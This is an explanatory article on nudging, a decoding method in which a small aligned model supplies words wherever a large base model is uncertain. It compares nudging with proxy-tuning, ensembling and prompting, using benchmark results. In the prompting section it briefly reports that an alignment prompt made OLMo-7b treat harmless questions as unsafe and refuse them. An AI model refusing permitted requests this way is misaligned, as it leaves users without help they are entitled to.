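# Nudging: steering a large base language model with tokens from a small aligned model

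## How nudging works and the measurements behind it

Nudging gets a large language model to follow instructions without training it further. The large model, which has only learned to predict text, writes most of the answer. Wherever it gives no next word a high probability, a much smaller model trained to follow instructions supplies the word instead. Neither model's weights change, because the method acts only during decoding, when a trained model generates its output.

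Three researchers at the University of California, Irvine proposed nudging in an October 2024 preprint, *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), whose title ended "via Model Collaboration". The Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version, *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2025), at its annual meeting in Vienna in July 2025, with the title's ending changed to "via Guided Decoding". The researchers use "alignment" mainly to mean getting a model to follow instructions helpfully and safely, and set aside the broader sense of conformity to human values.

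A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, which is appended to the text before the model runs again. Greedy decoding, which the Irvine group used in all their experiments, always picks the most probable token. That token's probability, called the top-1 probability, is a rough measure of the model's certainty. A value of 0.95 means the model strongly favors one token, while 0.15 means the probability is spread over several.

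A base model has had no training beyond this prediction task, and it makes a poor assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual failures: a base model repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background, or answers in a form that people find unhelpful. Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, managed two of these at once in an example from the nudging preprint. The question was how many slices of apple a family ate, if one child ate a single slice, her sister one more than her, and her brother one more than the sister. The model answered that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then started writing out the question again. (The answer is 6.)

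Developers turn a base model into an aligned model with further training. Instruction tuning shows it example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers that people prefer. Developers have to repeat this for every size of model in every family, which is expensive for the largest models. Fei and colleagues cite Tulu 3 405B, whose reinforcement learning stage alone took 11,776 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. If one small aligned model could replace that training, a developer could release a large base model and make it usable the same day. Whether it can depends on how much alignment training changes the base model.

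### What alignment training changes

Lin and colleagues measured this token by token. They had an aligned model answer a question using greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they gave the base version of the model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

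In a comparison of Llama-2-7b and its chat version on 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were among the base model's top three. Two more pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The reported share of shifted tokens, those outside the top three, is 5 to 7 percent across the three pairs, although the 92.2 percent figure implies nearly 8 percent for the first pair.

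The shifted tokens mostly affected style and manner, such as "However", "Here", "To", "Thank", and words that begin a refusal, like "sorry" and "cannot". Factual tokens were usually unshifted. In one answer, after a polite opening phrase, the base model's first choices already included the key word, "Chihuahua", and the details of the dog's weight and length. The models differed most at the start of an answer. From about the fifth token on, the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, better than fifth in the base model's list.

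*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which starting with "To find" moves a model from a direct and sometimes wrong answer to a structured, step-by-step one. Nudging uses this effect. The inserted words carry little information themselves, but they change what the base model is likely to write next.

Lin and colleagues took their counts as strong support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and that later training mostly teaches it a format. The counts don't establish this, because two models can prefer the same token at most positions and still process the text differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced one effect of post-training to weights in the early layers, found that it substantively affected the quality of the models' judgments, and concluded that the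 change was not confined to output format. Nudging doesn't require the hypothesis, only the narrower finding that the visible differences fall at few positions and that the base model can continue sensibly from them.

That narrower finding has held up reasonably well on newer models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks and found 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted after supervised fine-tuning, with smaller changes after reinforcement learning. The important exception is models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with base and instruction-tuned models of 1.5 billion. The rate at which their first-choice tokens differed fell to about 20 percent early in the answer, then climbed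 back to around 30 percent and stayed there. The differing tokens were still largely stylistic ("wait", "perhaps", "alternatively") and clustered at the openings of sentences. A nudging model would therefore have to keep adding tokens throughout a long chain of reasoning, whereas in an ordinary chat answer it adds many of them near the beginning.

In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data closely matched the 32-billion-parameter one from the start. So the gap came mostly from the type of training and much less from size. This is encouraging for nudging, which is based on roughly that assumption.

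### Where to place the nudging words

Lin and colleagues had the aligned version of each model, so they could see where it differed from the base version. Nudging avoids training a large aligned model, so it has to predict where one would differ from the base model. Fei and colleagues proposed using the base model's uncertainty to make this prediction.

To test it, they took 200 samples from each of three tasks: GSM8K (school math word problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and just-eval-instruct (open-ended requests collected by Lin and colleagues). The base models were Llama-2-70b, Google's Gemma-2-27b and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7b, each paired with its aligned version. Following the earlier analysis, they called a position alignment-related when the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. They then measured how well the base model's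 top-1 probability predicted such positions.

The base model's top-1 probability predicted alignment-related positions well. Where it was below 0.1, the base model's first choice differed from the aligned model's more than 90 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80 percent of the alignment-related positions while flagging only 11 percent of all positions. These figures are for Llama-2-70b on GSM8K only. The paper plots the other models and tasks in an appendix and describes the same trend there, with the base model disagreeing with its aligned version more often when it is less certain.

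The base model's uncertainty catches 80 percent of alignment-related positions, but it probably flags many others too. Suppose alignment-related positions made up 5 to 8 percent of the text here, as they did for the smaller models that Lin and colleagues studied. The 80 percent caught would then be 4 to 6.4 percent of all positions. Since 11 percent of positions are flagged, between a third and three fifths of those flagged would be alignment-related. At the rest, the base model is unsure for some other reason, perhaps because several phrasings would do or because the arithmetic is hard. Using the small model's token does no harm when several phrasings would do, but when the arithmetic is hard, that token may be worse than the large model's own best guess.

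The base model's probabilities were measured along answers written entirely by the aligned model. During nudging, the preceding text is a mixture of both models' output, mostly the base model's, so the pattern of the base model's certainty may differ.

A more serious gap is that nudging can miss changes at positions where the base model is confident. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba studied Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. With one training recipe, SimpleRL, the changes fell mainly where the base model had been uncertain. With another, DAPO, which allows larger updates and produced the stronger model, training also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions, and a threshold on certainty would miss those changes. Supervised fine-tuning made more changes, but a larger share of them fell at uncertain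 positions than with DAPO, so nudging's trigger suits them better.

The same team let the base model write solutions to AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and inserted tokens from the SimpleRL version where the two models' predictions diverged. Replacing under 4 percent of tokens raised accuracy from about 8 percent to 25 percent, matching the trained model. But this method used the large trained model to choose both the positions and the tokens, and nudging has to make both choices without that model.

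### Whether a small model can supply them

The paper next tests whether a small aligned model chooses much the same tokens at these positions as a large one. For each model family, it compares the smallest aligned model with the largest and counts how often the large model's first choice is among the small model's top three.

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
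| Llama-2, 7b and 70b | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 2b and 27b | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 1b and 7b | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that aligned models of different sizes usually produce similar tokens at these positions, which is fair for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 on mathematics but not for OLMo. On GSM8K, the small OLMo model's top three candidates left out the large model's choice 62 percent of the time. This is probably because the 1-billion-parameter model is weak. The size gap does not explain it, since the two OLMo models are closer in relative size than either of the other pairs. All nine figures also favor the method, because greedy decoding uses only the small model's first choice, which will match the large model's choice less often than its top three will.

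A developer therefore cannot assume that any small aligned model will write what the large one would have written. Disagreement between the two need not ruin the result. "Sure," and "Great," open an answer about equally well, so a mismatch between them does no harm. Nudged OLMo-7b even scored slightly higher on average than the aligned OLMo-7b in the paper's benchmarks, despite the poor agreement. The result seems to depend on whether the inserted word leads the base model toward a useful answer, which the table does not measure.

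### The algorithm

The procedure has one main setting, the uncertainty threshold γ (gamma). The base model writes for as long as its top-1 probability stays above γ. In symbols, for a question *q*, an accepted answer *a* and the newly proposed tokens *c* before position *i*, the nudging model steps in at the first *i* where

max P_base( · | *q*, *a*, *c*_<*i* ) < γ.

One round runs as follows.

1. The base model reads the question and the answer so far, and proposes the next 16 tokens.
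2. The program goes through the proposal from left to right and compares the top-1 probability at each token with γ. Tokens above the threshold join the answer.
3. At the first token below the threshold, the program discards that token and everything after it. If all 16 pass, it keeps them all and starts a new round.
4. After a discard, the nudging model reads the question and the accepted text, laid out in its own chat format, and writes a continuation of up to 16 tokens.
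5. If the continuation finishes with an end-of-sequence token, the marker a model emits when its answer is complete, the program appends the whole continuation and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes from there.

The loop also stops after 100 rounds or 512 tokens.

When Fei and colleagues tested nudging on benchmarks, they used a γ of 0.4 with Llama-2 and 0.3 with Gemma-2 and OLMo, and they recommend one of these two values as a default. Both are lower than the 0.5 used in the paper's measurement, so in practice the program flags fewer positions and catches fewer of the alignment-related ones. The intervention rate, the share of output tokens that come from the nudging model, was around 10 percent. It differs from the share of positions below γ because one inserted word can span several tokens and the final continuation can run to 16 tokens.

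The 16-token lookahead lets the program query each model in short stretches instead of switching between them at every token, though it also means discarding some of what the base model proposes. The lookahead also determines how answers end. Base models are bad at stopping, as the apple example shows, so the nudging model writes the ending itself when it can finish within 16 tokens. But the program consults the nudging model only when the base model is uncertain, so a base model that confidently moves on to an invented second question could continue for some time.

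A simple heuristic controls repetition. If the base model's proposal already appears in the answer, the program ends the round and switches to the nudging model, regardless of the probabilities. If the nudging model then proposes the same word three rounds in a row, the program ends the answer.

Nudging inserts whole words because inserting single tokens had led to worse answers. With Llama-2 on GSM8K, the nudging model began most of its answers with the token "Sure". When the program inserted only that token, the base model tended to complete it with "ly", and answers that opened with "Surely" were usually worse. The program now splits the nudging model's continuation at the spaces and takes the first piece, here "Sure," with its comma. The comma ends the word, so the base model has to go on to the next one.

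Whole words also let models from different families work together. Each family has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and a token in Gemma-2's vocabulary may have no counterpart in Llama-2's. A method that combines two models' probabilities token by token has to match up the vocabularies first. Nudging passes plain text between the models, which each model tokenizes itself. The threshold test uses only the base model's probabilities, so the program never has to compare the two models' distributions. The online demo, *Inference-time Alignment with Nudging*, offers Llama-2-70B and two Mistral models as base models, with small aligned models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families to nudge them.

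### A worked example

The paper illustrates the method with a word problem: if 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a school basketball team and 26 get a callback, how many do not? On its own, Llama-2-70b gives a wrong answer with no working. The paper then uses Llama-2-13b-chat to nudge it.

The inserted words in this example come from the paper, but the probabilities and the exact division into rounds are invented, and γ is 0.4. At the first position, the base model's best candidate has a probability of 0.12, since almost anything could follow a bare question. The program discards the whole proposal and takes "Sure," from the nudging model. The base model proposes again, but its first token has a probability of only 0.31, so the nudging model adds "I'd". The continuation is now easy to predict, so the base model's probabilities stay above 0.8 and it finishes the sentence without more tokens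 from the nudging model.

At the start of the next sentence, the top-1 probability drops to 0.25 because the text could go straight to a number or begin an explanation, and this choice decides the answer. The nudging model supplies "So," and, after another low value, "let's". This opening commits the text to working through the problem. The large model then calculates that 39 + 4 = 43 students tried out and 43 − 26 = 17 missed the cut. None of the nudging words contains a number or a fact about the problem.

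The same mechanism can steer a base model away from a task it was at least attempting. In one example from Fei and colleagues, the prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70b alone produced a string of mostly suitable adjectives ("young, yummy, yogic") and then got stuck repeating itself. With nudging, it opened politely, restated the request, and offered "You are a helpful assistant". On the same task, OLMo-7b was uncertain at every token, so the 1-billion-parameter nudging model wrote the entire answer and got it wrong.

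## Comparison with proxy-tuning, ensembling and prompting

Other methods also make a large base model follow instructions without training it, either by combining its predictions with those of smaller models or by using a carefully written prompt. Fei and colleagues compared nudging with both kinds. Nudging had the best average benchmark scores, although a few unusual tasks account for much of its lead. Its reported speed advantage comes mostly from how they ran the methods.

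### How proxy-tuning works

The closest competitor is proxy-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) assumed that alignment training shifts a large model's preferences much as it shifts a small model's. If so, a program can measure the shift on a small model and add it to the large one.

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Proxy-tuning changes the scores before this step:

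P(next token) = softmax[ s_large + s_small tuned − s_small untuned ]

Here is an invented example with only three candidate tokens, at the start of an answer to a math problem.

| Candidate | Large base model | Small tuned | Small untuned | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 52% | 7% |
| "To" | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 19% | 91% |
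| "Question" | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 29% | 2% |

On its own, the large model would immediately answer with a number. Training greatly raised the small model's score for "To", which usually opens an explanation, and adding that increase to the large model's scores gives "To" the highest score.

Nudging would have kept "21" here, because the base model's top-1 probability is 0.52, above the usual threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. Unlike nudging, proxy-tuning can overturn a fairly confident prediction, which matters because some alignment training changes confident predictions too. But proxy-tuning has to run three models at every token, while nudging uses two and runs the small one only occasionally.

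Proxy-tuning and nudging produce text that differs less than their designs suggest. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the base model's first choice of token at 13.5 percent of positions on GSM8K and at up to 24.6 percent on their other tasks, mostly early in the answer. Nudging's intervention rate is around 10 percent. In the models' GSM8K equations, proxy-tuning had more influence on the left side, where the model sets up a calculation, than on the right, where only one answer is correct. This fits the earlier finding that alignment mostly changes style and approach.

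Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7b and its chat version to steer Llama-2-70b, and reported closing 88 percent of the gap between the large base model and its own chat version, averaged over five tests. The results varied widely between tests. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 32.0 percent, against 51.8 for the chat model, which closes 53 percent of the gap. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model scored 85.1 against the chat model's 79.6, which counts as closing 121 percent of the gap and raises the average.

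### The head-to-head test

Fei and colleagues tested nudging, proxy-tuning and a simpler method called average ensembling on 200 samples from each of 11 benchmarks. At each position, the ensemble takes the five most probable tokens from both the base model and the small nudging model, and averages each token's probability across the two lists. If a token is on only one list, its probability is halved. The small model's probabilities therefore get the same weight as the base model's for every token, including those in facts and arithmetic.

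The table gives average scores. The figures in brackets leave out last-letter concatenation, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words.

| Method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ensemble | 48.0 (51.3) | 65.9 (67.5) | 36.9 (40.6) |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 (56.2) | 61.2 (64.8) | 36.3 (40.0) |
| Nudging | 58.0 (59.9) | 70.9 (69.4) | 42.0 (46.2) |

More than half of nudging's lead over proxy-tuning with Gemma-2 comes from last-letter concatenation, where nudging scored 86.0 and proxy-tuning 25.3. Gemma-2's small aligned model solves under 5 percent of these problems alone, so its token scores are probably a poor guide to the next letter. Proxy-tuning applies those scores anyway, whereas nudging uses the large model's letters wherever that model is confident.

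Without this task, nudging still leads proxy-tuning by about four to six points in every family. That lead is probably real, because with 200 questions, chance can easily move the score on one task by three or four points, but it moves an average over ten or eleven tasks by only about one. With Gemma-2, the lead over plain ensembling falls to under two points, which is too small to be sure of.

With Gemma-2, proxy-tuning was also ahead on all three sets of math problems and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The margins were between two and five points, so none of these wins is conclusive by itself.

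The comparison may have put proxy-tuning at a disadvantage. The method is meant to use scores for the whole vocabulary, but Fei and colleagues kept only the 100 most probable tokens from each model and considered only tokens on all three lists. This could remove the tokens that matter most, since a token that training has made much more likely may not be in the untuned model's top 100. In one of the original proxy-tuning experiments, the method got a large model to put four hash marks before its final answer more than 99.7 percent of the time, a format that only the small tuned model had learned. A cutoff at 100 tokens might have prevented that.

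However, the cutoff doesn't seem to have seriously harmed proxy-tuning with Llama-2. Proxy-tuned Llama-2-70b scored 42.5 on GSM8K in this comparison, well above the 32.0 that Liu and colleagues had reported, perhaps because the new prompt asked for reasoning steps. Nudging had another small advantage because it used the best threshold found for each model family. Proxy-tuning has an optional setting for the strength of the shift, which is left at 1 in the formula used here.

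### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning and ensembling originally needed models with a shared vocabulary. Fei and colleagues counted it as an advantage that nudging does not need one, but a method first posted in June 2025 has since removed the restriction.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts a model that predicts tokens into one that predicts bytes, the units in which computers store text. Its program, ByteSampler, finds all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every converted model then chooses from the same small set of bytes, so a program can add or average the models' predictions even if their original vocabularies differ.

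They used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models, one tuned and one not.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Small tuned model | Proxy-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

The combination is far better than either model alone on GSM8K and MMLU. On AlpacaEval 2 it only equals the small tuned model, so the larger model added nothing measurable there. Working in bytes is also slower, because the program has to make a prediction for each character, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

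A shared vocabulary may not be enough for proxy-tuning if the models were trained on very different text. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) applied proxy-tuning to Llemma-34B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. It scored 58.5 on GSM8K when the small models came from the Llemma family, but only 30.0 when they came from the general-purpose Llama family. The Llama and OLMo2 models are both general-purpose, which may be why they combined well. Nudging is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on training changing both models in the same way.

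### Learning when to switch

Shen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared proxy-tuning with their own method, Co-LLM. Like nudging, Co-LLM uses one model to generate each token and switches between models partway through an answer. But the roles are reversed, with a small fine-tuned model writing by default and a large untuned model taking over when needed.

Co-LLM learns when to switch between models. A small added component uses the small model's internal state to estimate the probability that the large model should write the next token. During training, the probability of each correct token is an average of the two models' probabilities, weighted by this estimate. Training therefore favors switching wherever the large model gives the correct token a higher probability. After training, the researchers choose a switching threshold for each task on a small validation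 set.

With Llama models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, Co-LLM scored 45.0 on a 200-question sample of GSM8K, compared with 34.5 for the fine-tuned small model alone. Proxy-tuning scored 52.5 and was also slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks, but it had to call the large model for every token.

One of the simpler versions that Shen and colleagues tested ran both models at every position and took the token from whichever was more certain. This scored 38.0 on GSM8K, seven points below the learned rule. Nudging's rule is different because it uses only the large model's certainty, but the result suggests that a trained switch could improve on a fixed threshold. However, the switch would need training for every task and pair of models, which nudging is designed to avoid.

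### Prompting the base model

In-context alignment is the simplest alternative and needs no second model. It puts a fixed set of instructions and example answers before every request, and the base model continues in the same manner. URIAL, the version designed by Lin and colleagues, uses a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The answers open by engaging with the question, use numbered points where appropriate, and close with a short summary. One declines a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money and offers constructive advice.

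The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, but because it never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result. With this prompt, Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 on just-eval-instruct, where a GPT model graded answers from 1 to 5. This was slightly above the chat version's 4.67. Lin and colleagues cautioned that tasks such as coding and mathematics might need training.

Fei and colleagues gave the same three-example prompt to their own base models.

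| Test | Method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | In-context alignment | 46.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| | Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Open-ended requests (1 to 5) | In-context alignment | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| | Nudging | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |

(The paper gives the first Llama-2 figure as 47.6 in one table and 46.6 in another. The individual task scores average to 46.6.)

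Nudging has a clearly higher benchmark average than the prompt, but the prompt did better on exam questions. On MMLU, the prompt led by 63.9 to 57.4 with Llama-2 and by 70.4 to 66.8 with Gemma-2. It also led with both families on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A few artificial tasks lowered its average the most. With Llama-2, it scored 9.2 at tracking whether a coin has been flipped, against 57.4 for nudging, and 8.7 on last-letter concatenation, against 38.7. Without those two tasks, nudging's average lead with Llama-2 shrinks from 11 points to 5.

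The prompt failed more seriously with OLMo-7b. It made the model treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, so the model got none of the coin problems right. A prompt that works for one model family can evidently fail badly with another.

A prompt written for everyday conversation was unlikely to do well on symbolic puzzles. Lin and colleagues also had an eight-example version that included mathematics and coding, which might have been a stronger baseline. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found another weakness when it tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. The prompted models were competitive on the first question, though most still scored below their instruction-tuned versions. They did much worse on the follow-up, probably because the prompt contains no examples of multi-turn conversations.

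A good prompt seems about as effective as nudging for getting a base model to handle single everyday requests, and it is easier to set up. Nudging is the safer choice for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning.

### Speed and cost

Nudging ran 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems with Gemma-2 models. Nudging took 286 seconds, the average ensemble 3,026 and proxy-tuning 5,330. However, Fei and colleagues ran all three through API calls, in which a program sends text to a model server and waits for a reply, without prefix caching. Prefix caching stores a model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Without it, every call starts from the beginning of the question.

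This setup puts any method that makes a call for every token at a large disadvantage. For an answer of *n* tokens, proxy-tuning makes *n* calls to each of three models, while nudging makes roughly 0.1*n* calls to each of two. The 18.6 figure mainly reflects this difference.

The gap is much smaller when the models run on local hardware. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 times as long as running a tuned model of that size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 2.4 times as long, because the two small models make up more of the total work. When they ran the three models in parallel on separate chips, the delay almost disappeared.

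Fei and colleagues also built a version of nudging with prefix caching. With a 7-billion-parameter nudging model, Llama-2-70b ran at 0.87 times its throughput alone, so it took about 15 percent longer. Proxy-tuning took 1.5 times as long as the base model alone, which suggests that nudging is roughly 1.3 times as fast as proxy-tuning. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different hardware and software, but it is much closer than 18.6 to the speedup a developer with local models should expect.

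Ensembles can be made faster too. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) has one model draft several tokens, then checks them against the combined prediction. The output follows exactly the same distribution as an ordinary ensemble's, and the paper proves that a weighted ensemble run this way need never be slower than an ordinary one. *When to Ensemble* (2025) extends the idea to models with different tokenizers.

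Nudging has an advantage over proxy-tuning for customers who use hosted models, because it needs only the probability of the top token. Many API providers reveal probabilities for at most the top five tokens, and the three models in proxy-tuning may have no token in common among their top five.

But the API version of nudging wastes much of what the large model writes, because the program discards the rest of a proposal once it reaches an uncertain token. Fei and colleagues derived an upper limit on the waste. Suppose a finished answer contains *N* nudging tokens and *B* base tokens, and let *L* be the length of each proposal. Each nudging token can cost at most *L* discarded tokens, so the base model discards at most *NL* out of *B* + *NL*. Writing *R_N* for the intervention rate, *N* / (*N* + *B*), the discarded share is at most

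L / (1/R_N + L − 1).

For Llama-2 on just-eval-instruct, *R_N* was 15.7 percent. With *L* = 16, the expected share of discarded tokens is 16 / (6.37 + 15), or about 75 percent, and the measured share was 73.3 percent. The large model therefore generated nearly four tokens for each one it contributed to the answer. Gemma-2 needed nudging less often, and its measured share was 47.5 percent. Shorter proposals would waste fewer tokens but require more calls. A developer running the models locally can avoid this trade-off by checking each token as the base model produces it.

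Serving many users at once may be harder. In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) object to any method that uses a model's uncertainty to decide when to intervene. Servers process requests in large batches to keep their chips busy, and if requests pause at different points, the whole batch may have to wait for the slowest. STARS checks every request after a fixed number of tokens, so the whole batch pauses together. With 64 requests in a batch, it produced 185.0 tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for CARDS, a method that pauses according to uncertainty. But CARDS gave somewhat better answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 64.5 percent of its answers beat or tied the unaligned model's, compared with 60.2 percent for STARS.

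Quamar and colleagues did not test nudging, and the objection applies to it only in part. At each pause, CARDS has a separate model score the text and may discard a whole segment, whereas nudging only needs a word from a small model. Requests in a batch would still need different models at different moments, which proxy-tuning avoids by doing the same work at every token. A server could run the nudging model alongside the base model all the time and ignore most of its output. This would add little computation when the nudging model is a tenth of the base model's size, but it would lose part of the saving from running the nudging model rarely.

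## Tests and revisions by other researchers

Most of the evidence on nudging comes from the group that designed it. In 2026 other groups ran it on newer models and proposed changes to its rules. It still helped on math problems, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the choice of small model.

### Results across model families

In *To Intervene or Not* (2026), Gan, Li and Luo at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested nine pairings of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The nudging models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the base models had 8 to 9 billion, and the uncertainty threshold was 0.4. The table shows the share of 100 sampled GSM8K problems that each of six pairs solved. The last column shows the share of the gap between the base model and its fine-tuned version that nudging closed.

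| Nudging model and base model | Base alone | Nudged | Fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 21% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Llama to Llama | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Gemma to Gemma | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 63% |

For Llama to Llama, the share of the gap closed is (0.58 − 0.11) / (0.87 − 0.11), or about 62 percent. A score from 100 questions can easily be off by ten points, so the true share could be from about half to three quarters. When Gan and colleagues ran Llama to Gemma on the full test set, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.59, which would lower its share to about 50 percent.

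The two Qwen pairs did much worse. Qwen3-1.7B solved 53 percent of the problems by itself, against 45 percent for the small Gemma model, but when it nudged Llama-3.1-8B, the pair solved only 27 percent. Gan and colleagues also report that Qwen failed on all six of their benchmarks when it nudged the larger Qwen base model, even though both models belong to the same family. One possible reason is that Qwen3-1.7B can write out long reasoning before it answers, and a few words near the start may not be enough to make a base model do the same.

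Nudging also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.58 by itself, but only 0.45 to 0.51 when nudged by each of three small models. That is about as well as the small models did alone (0.46 to 0.50).

These results may understate how well nudging works. Gan and colleagues describe a version that inserts single tokens, whereas the original inserts whole words. If their code matches that description, they tested a weaker method, which may have hurt results most for pairs of models from different families, because their tokenizers differ.

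### What a high intervention rate indicates

Pairs tended to score lower when the nudging model supplied more of the text. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks (GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest), and most of the poor results occurred at intervention rates above about 20 percent. On GSM8K, the two Qwen pairs had rates of 22 to 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for Llama to Gemma.

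Gan and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. The small model often does poorly at the same places as the base model, so it may insert a wrong token. The base model then continues from the error and becomes uncertain more often, which triggers more interventions. In their example, a nudging model writes a plus sign where the problem needs a minus, the intervention rate rises to 28 percent, and the answer is wrong. A better nudging model leads to the right answer with an intervention rate of 12 percent.

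The explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Hard questions would make a base model uncertain more often and also lead to more wrong answers, whichever model supplied the words. The nine pairs also use only three nudging models. Since the Qwen pairs have the highest rates in the main comparison, the pattern could largely reflect one unsuitable model.

Gan and colleagues then limited the intervention rate directly. Once the nudging model's share passed 15 percent, the program rejected all further help. If frequent interventions were themselves the problem, scores should have risen. They fell for all four pairs tested on GSM8K:

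| Pair | No cap | Cap at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Each drop is small for a sample of 100, but there was a drop in all four cases. Llama to Gemma may have dropped, even though its average rate was already below the cap, because nudges cluster at the start of an answer. If the program calculates the share as it goes, a single inserted word among the first few would push the share above 15 percent, and the cap would then block the opening words that matter most.

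Gan and colleagues conclude that a high rate is a symptom of poor guidance, which fits the experiment. Developers can still use the rate as a warning sign, since they can measure it on a small sample without knowing the correct answers. A rate well above 20 percent is a reason to try another nudging model.

As another possible warning sign, they measured how often the nudging model's token was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. This frequency did not predict performance on any benchmark. However, with only nine pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship.

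### Blending the two models' predictions

The remedy that Gan and colleagues propose, BlendIn, keeps nudging's trigger but no longer accepts the small model's token automatically. Where the base model's top-1 probability is below 0.4, the program averages the two models' probabilities for every token:

P_blend(w) = α · P_nudge(w) + (1 − α) · P_base(w)

It then picks the token with the highest result. The weight α depends on how certain each model is:

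α = p_nudge / (p_base + p_nudge) + 0.1 · P_base(t)

Here p_nudge and p_base are the two models' top-1 probabilities, and *t* is the nudging model's most likely token. The last term adds a little weight if the base model also gives *t* a high probability. The program caps α at 1.

Suppose the base model gives a minus sign a probability of 0.35 and a plus sign 0.20, while the nudging model gives the plus sign 0.25 and the minus sign 0.20. Ordinary nudging would insert the plus sign. In BlendIn, the nudging model's weight, α, is 0.25 / 0.60 + 0.02, or about 0.44. The blended probabilities are about 0.22 for the plus sign and 0.28 for the minus sign, so BlendIn selects the minus sign, as the base model would.

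BlendIn can make a difference like this only when the nudging model has low confidence in its top token. If the two models share a vocabulary, the formula implies that BlendIn will choose any token to which the nudging model gives a probability above about 0.63, which has the same result as inserting that token directly. This probably explains why BlendIn and nudging had identical scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA for the Llama-to-Llama and Gemma-to-Gemma pairs.

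The paper's advertised gain of up to 50 percent comes from a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, or five more prompts out of 100. On GSM8K, the largest gain was from 0.27 to 0.31, for the Qwen to Llama pair. Gan and colleagues also ran three pairs on the full test sets, where most of the improvement disappeared. None of the three GSM8K scores changed, one TruthfulQA score rose by a point, and two XSTest scores rose by one and two points. These changes are well within the error bars, which are about 3 points on TruthfulQA and up to 6 on XSTest.

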